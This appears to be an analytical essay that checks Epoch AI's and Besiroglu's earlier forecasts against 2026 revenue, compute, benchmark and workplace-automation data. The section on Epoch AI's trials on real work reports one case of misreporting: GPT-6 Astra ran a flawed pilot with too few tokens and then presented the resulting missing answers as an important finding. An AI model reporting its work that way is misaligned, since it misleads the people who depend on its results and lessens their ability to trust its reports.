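Two chapters of the interview were about investment and its returns. According to the 2024 report, investors might be persuaded if, for example, a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year.

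OpenAI's accounts allow a rough test. The company took in about $6 billion from August to December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable*. It then earned $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026). Revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which suggests about $3 billion for July. In billions of dollars, the twelve months after GPT-5's release come to:

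6 + 5.7 + 6.7 + 3 ≈ 21

OpenAI therefore just passed the mark, but not with GPT-5 alone, because the total covers everything the company sold and GPT-5 was its leading model only until December. On a strict reading, the test was not met. It was written for a time when a developer could expect one model to remain its leading model for a year.

Anthropic's sales are better evidence of demand. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* that the company's revenue exceeded $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. You and Bye (2026) estimated in *An update on AI’s most important number* that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. That total is slightly overstated, because Anthropic counts the full price that customers pay through cloud platforms, while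 OpenAI counts only its own share. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, and up from $10.1 billion in the second. Most of its spending goes on compute. The company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Revenue for the year looks likely to be around $35 billion, so compute alone would cost some $15 billion more than OpenAI earns. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, less than it earned in the second. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

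A training run in 2030 would cost far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of building and equipping a 1 GW data centre at about $38 billion, so a 6 GW site would cost about $230 billion. That is more than twice the two companies' combined annualised revenue in August 2026. If revenue triples once more, it will exceed the cost of the site, which would also serve customers and train other models afterwards. In 2024 Epoch AI called spending on this scale "at least plausible", and the case for it is considerably stronger now.

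### Whether growth will slow

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that investment in compute would slow because each expansion takes longer than the last. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors who want to see the returns on one expansion before paying for the next therefore have to wait longer each time. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. By that estimate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030.

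The slowdown has not happened so far. The argument for it was based on OpenAI's compute spending growing 2.2-fold a year, but that spending has since tripled. Meta's Hyperion site was used as an example of long delays, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects it to be completed in 2028. Investors have been willing to fund further scaling before earlier spending has made a profit.

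A more serious difficulty is that the leading developers cannot expand faster than the chip industry forever. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if their compute keeps outgrowing the world total at its recent pace, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could quadruple their compute each year only if the world total also quadrupled, which would require the industry's spending to more than double annually. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

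Even sustaining the present growth in chip sales would be expensive. Epoch AI found that a dollar buys 49 per cent more computing performance each year, so selling 2.5 times as much performance each year requires spending about 1.7 times as much. At that rate, annual spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to nearly $5 trillion in 2029, more than 4 per cent of current world output. There would still be enough chips for a run of 2e29 FLOP with much slower growth, but the hundreds of millions of H100-equivalents projected above depend on that spending.

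Growth in training compute could also slow if training runs stop getting longer. The 40 per cent yearly increase in their length accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Without that increase, and with nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. That is less than the 4.4-fold a year needed from Grok 4 onwards, although developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

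Whether investors will keep paying is less certain. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, leaving further growth dependent on borrowing or reserves. In August, in a study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's overview, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Money was still easy to raise in November, when OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

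In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI had argued that growth would continue. It expected the largest training run to reach about 1e29 FLOP by 2030, half the 2024 figure, which would require training compute to grow 3.7 times a year from Grok 4. It noted that developers' revenue was tripling every year, a rate that would take it to hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and that companies had already committed to the next generation of data centres. Both points have held up well. Revenue has grown even faster, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, compared with the 2.3-fold annual growth the study assumed. But the study found spending plans consistent with the trend only until 2028. Because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, investors will have to decide by then whether to pay for a 1e29 FLOP run in 2030.

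## What AI systems can do and how much work they have automated

Epoch AI thought scaling might bring a jump in ability by 2030 like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but that comparison is hard to check. Besiroglu was more specific in April 2025, when he told Patel which abilities AI still lacked, what would change his mind, and when AI might be able to do all remote work.

### Besiroglu's date for full automation

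Patel asked Besiroglu and Erdil when they expected a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could replace a person who works entirely at a computer. Erdil answered "around 2045". Besiroglu was a little more optimistic, and asked whether the system had to do most things or literally everything. For literally everything, he said, "Just shade Ege's predictions by five years or by 20% or something." Taking five years off Erdil's date gives 2040, and taking 20 per cent off the twenty years that remained gives 2041. The chapter's title puts AGI three decades away, which is later than both men's estimates.

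Besiroglu began with the abilities AI had gained as training compute grew. Since about 2012, the training compute of the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). AI had gained roughly one major ability for every three orders of magnitude: first complex games such as Go, then language, then abstract reasoning, including coding and perhaps mathematics. He suggested that an AI remote worker might need several more abilities, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting on its own, and understanding images and sound as well as a person does.

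At the historical pace, three more abilities would take about nine years and nine more orders of magnitude of compute. But Besiroglu thought compute might grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories used up a sizeable share of world output.

The 2025 date therefore does not conflict with the forecast he discussed in October 2024. That forecast was for a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, or four orders of magnitude, and the limits behind it are one of his reasons for expecting full automation to take so long. It is harder to tell whether he sounded more optimistic in the ten minutes of the 2024 interview about abilities in 2030, because the Future of Life Institute published no transcript.

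Patel's main objection was that new abilities had recently required little extra compute. Teaching a trained model to reason had taken perhaps 1 per cent more, and he asked why teaching it to act on its own should be different. Besiroglu replied that reasoning only looked easy in hindsight. A developer trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would first have needed tens of thousands of GPUs, trillions of tokens of training data, and ways to make the model fast enough to be useful. Besiroglu expected agency to look easy too once achieved, but only after years of work on everything it depends on.

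### What the tests show

Patel's objection looks stronger now than it did then. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At those rates, the gain from September 2024 to December 2026 is about 31 points, which would have taken non-reasoning models about five years. The largest known training run hardly grew in the second half of that period, so much of the gain probably came from better training methods and longer reasoning.

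A point on the index does not correspond to any fixed amount of work, and a model's overall score can hide uneven abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Progress has been fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Leading models solved less than 2 per cent of them when the set came out in November 2024, a month after the interview. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, research-level problems that are harder than the rest. GPT-6 Astra solved 98 per cent of Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

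On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of steering the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

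In April 2025, Erdil argued that reasoning models were not creative. He said they knew more mathematics than any person but had never produced a concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. That view is hard to maintain about a system that helped settle a question mathematicians had worked on for more than 160 years.

Besiroglu's explanation of why AI would become good at mathematics early has held up better. He relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for AI, and vice versa. Movement and perception evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but people have had very little time to evolve an aptitude for chess or algebra. People are therefore bad at algebra in absolute terms, and a machine can surpass them at it without being good at much else. He warned against treating such successes as signs of general competence.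 He also distinguished between problems that can be separated cleanly from their context, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and the messier work of deciding which problems are worth solving.

Besiroglu also said he would change his mind if an AI system downloaded a new video game that nobody had discussed online, learned to play it and finished it. The nearest published result is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

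Longer commercial games are closer to what he had in mind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. But players have written about the game for years, so it does not meet his condition. His test also required the same persistence across many kinds of long task. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task.

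### Trials on real work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his job over to AI, but the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial in October, in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use the necessary tools themselves. Epoch AI marked the results against a list of requirements, applying the standards it expects of employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

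Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65 per cent, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so they may have overcome less than 65 per cent of the difficulty.

One failure shows why the remaining third matters. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. Someone who read only the final write-up could easily have believed it. Finding such an error requires checking the experiment itself, which takes some of the time automation was supposed to save.

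Epoch AI published another round on 17 November. Hong (2026) ran it on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on the Capabilities Index, but none of the six met the employee standard.

The trial is small, and all the tasks come from one research institute. It also slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI also removes other tasks once AI can usually do them, the average score could stay well below 100 per cent even as AI takes over more of the work.

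AI systems show similar limits in freelance work but are improving faster. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the index came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that gain came from better software around the model.

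Even an AI with a high score there would leave much of a freelancer's job undone. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, noted that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and largely self-contained. Erdil had similarly told Patel that travel agents spend only a small part of their time booking flights and hotels, so an AI that can book a flight does not replace them.

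### Automating AI research

If AI could do AI research, it might speed up its own development long before it could do every other job. Better systems would make more discoveries, which would lead to better systems. People disagree about whether researchers or computers are the scarcer input.

Patel argued that a laboratory could run huge numbers of automated researchers in parallel, each improving a different part of the software. Some of their discoveries would reduce the computing power AI needs, so the same chips could run even more researchers. The supply of chips would also keep growing.

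The first of Erdil's two reasons for doubt was that research is harder to automate than coding tests suggest. Patel had cited a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Erdil objected that test tasks have to be compact and easy to score, such as repairing a deliberately scrambled model, whereas researchers usually work from vague instructions in a very large body of code. A person who did well on such tests would probably be a good researcher too, but that is because people have many other skills that an AI may lack.

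His other reason was that software progress depends heavily on compute. With more chips, researchers can run more and larger experiments, and some ideas can only be shown to work at large scale. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month. With ten times as many researchers, it can still run only 100. The extra researchers can help by choosing better experiments or finding ways to run them that need fewer chips, and the dispute is mainly about how much this can help. Besiroglu's research on the chess program Stockfish found that extra effort brought slightly less than proportional gains, which suggests that there are limits.

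OpenAI has since published the most detailed data on the question in *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

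These averages combine very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the work of writing code to run models for users. Agents are also more likely to fail at longer projects. An agent with a 46 per cent chance of completing each task in a five-task project will finish all five unaided about 2 per cent of the time.

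Even so, OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By September they ran agents for a combined 3.1 working days for every eight hours of human work, and the heaviest-using tenth each spent more than $7,000 a day at list prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. As agents take over the easier work, hard-to-automate tasks take up more of a researcher's time and could determine the overall pace of research.

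This evidence does not establish whether compute is the real limit. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown substantially, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, so either agents or compute could explain the rise. More experiments do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so the success rates do not describe research as a whole. A better test would compare teams with the same compute and different numbers of agents, or the same agents and different amounts of compute, and measure how much their models improved.

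### The argument for explosive growth

Besiroglu expected AI to speed up growth mainly by doing ordinary work across the whole economy, and he thought the emphasis on research was misplaced. He compared talking about an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities.

The 2024 report used the same idea to explain why investors might pay for enormous training runs. An AI system that captured 1 per cent of the world's $60 trillion in yearly wages would bring in $600 billion a year, or 12 per cent of a $5 trillion investment, before running costs. Epoch AI added that if AI replaced most or all human labour, standard economic models predict that the world economy's growth rate would rise at least tenfold, from about 3 per cent a year to about 30 per cent or more.

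Economists often describe production with a formula such as:

output = technology × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. A society can double its capital by saving and building more machines, but it cannot add workers in the same way. As machines are added, there are fewer workers to run each one, so each new machine adds less output. AI that could do any job would remove this limit, because investors could accumulate labour as they accumulate machines.

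For example, suppose an AI worker costs $60,000 to build, including the equipment it uses, and produces $20,000 a year after running costs. If its owners spend all the proceeds on more AI workers, their number will grow by a third every year. Some of those workers could do research and improve the technology, so doubling capital and labour would more than double output. Growth would keep accelerating as long as new ideas did not become too hard to find.

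Erdil and Besiroglu examined this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and found most of the nine objections they considered unlikely to be decisive. They still thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, even if AI could broadly replace human labour. Their open questions included how strictly governments would regulate AI, whether physical production would hold growth back, and how quickly automation would spread.

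Physical production could be a bottleneck because AI workers would not by themselves provide more land, metals or energy, or shorten the time it takes to build a factory. They could design better mines and power plants, but someone would still have to build them. Regulation could also slow these projects, or keep AI out of occupations such as medicine and law. But a country that restricted AI would give up a great deal of income if its rivals did not restrict it.

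AI's effect on economic growth also depends on how much work it automates and how quickly. If every product requires many tasks in fixed proportions, and people move to the tasks machines cannot yet do, automating half of the work doubles output. Spread over 20 years, that adds only 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. Automating 90 per cent of the work raises output tenfold, which means growth of about 26 per cent a year if it happens over ten years. Under these assumptions, explosive growth requires AI to automate nearly all work quickly.

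### AI use at work

Surveys from late 2026 show widespread but mostly light use of AI at work. In the third quarter, 53 per cent of US employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent said they used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026). About a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026).

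The effect on profits is spreading more slowly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, and that this share had not risen. Companies may need years to reorganise their work around a new tool, and some of the benefit may go to customers through lower prices. But a technology that was already replacing labour on a large scale would probably affect more companies' profits.

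The argument for explosive growth is about AI that can replace nearly all workers. These figures show how far the economy is from that condition, but they do not refute the argument. Epoch AI's trials suggest that one reason for the gap is that when an employee has to check and correct everything a model produces, the company saves some of that employee's time but still needs the employee.

Revenue is a rough guide to how much work companies are paying to have AI do. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in August was less than 0.2 per cent of the world's wages. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Erdil said that even the $100 billion a year OpenAI was forecasting for 2029 would be far too little to start a loop in which growth from AI paid for much more AI. Besiroglu told Patel that OpenAI reaching $100 billion would not change his views much, but that $500 billion would.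 By October 2026, OpenAI was about halfway to $100 billion.
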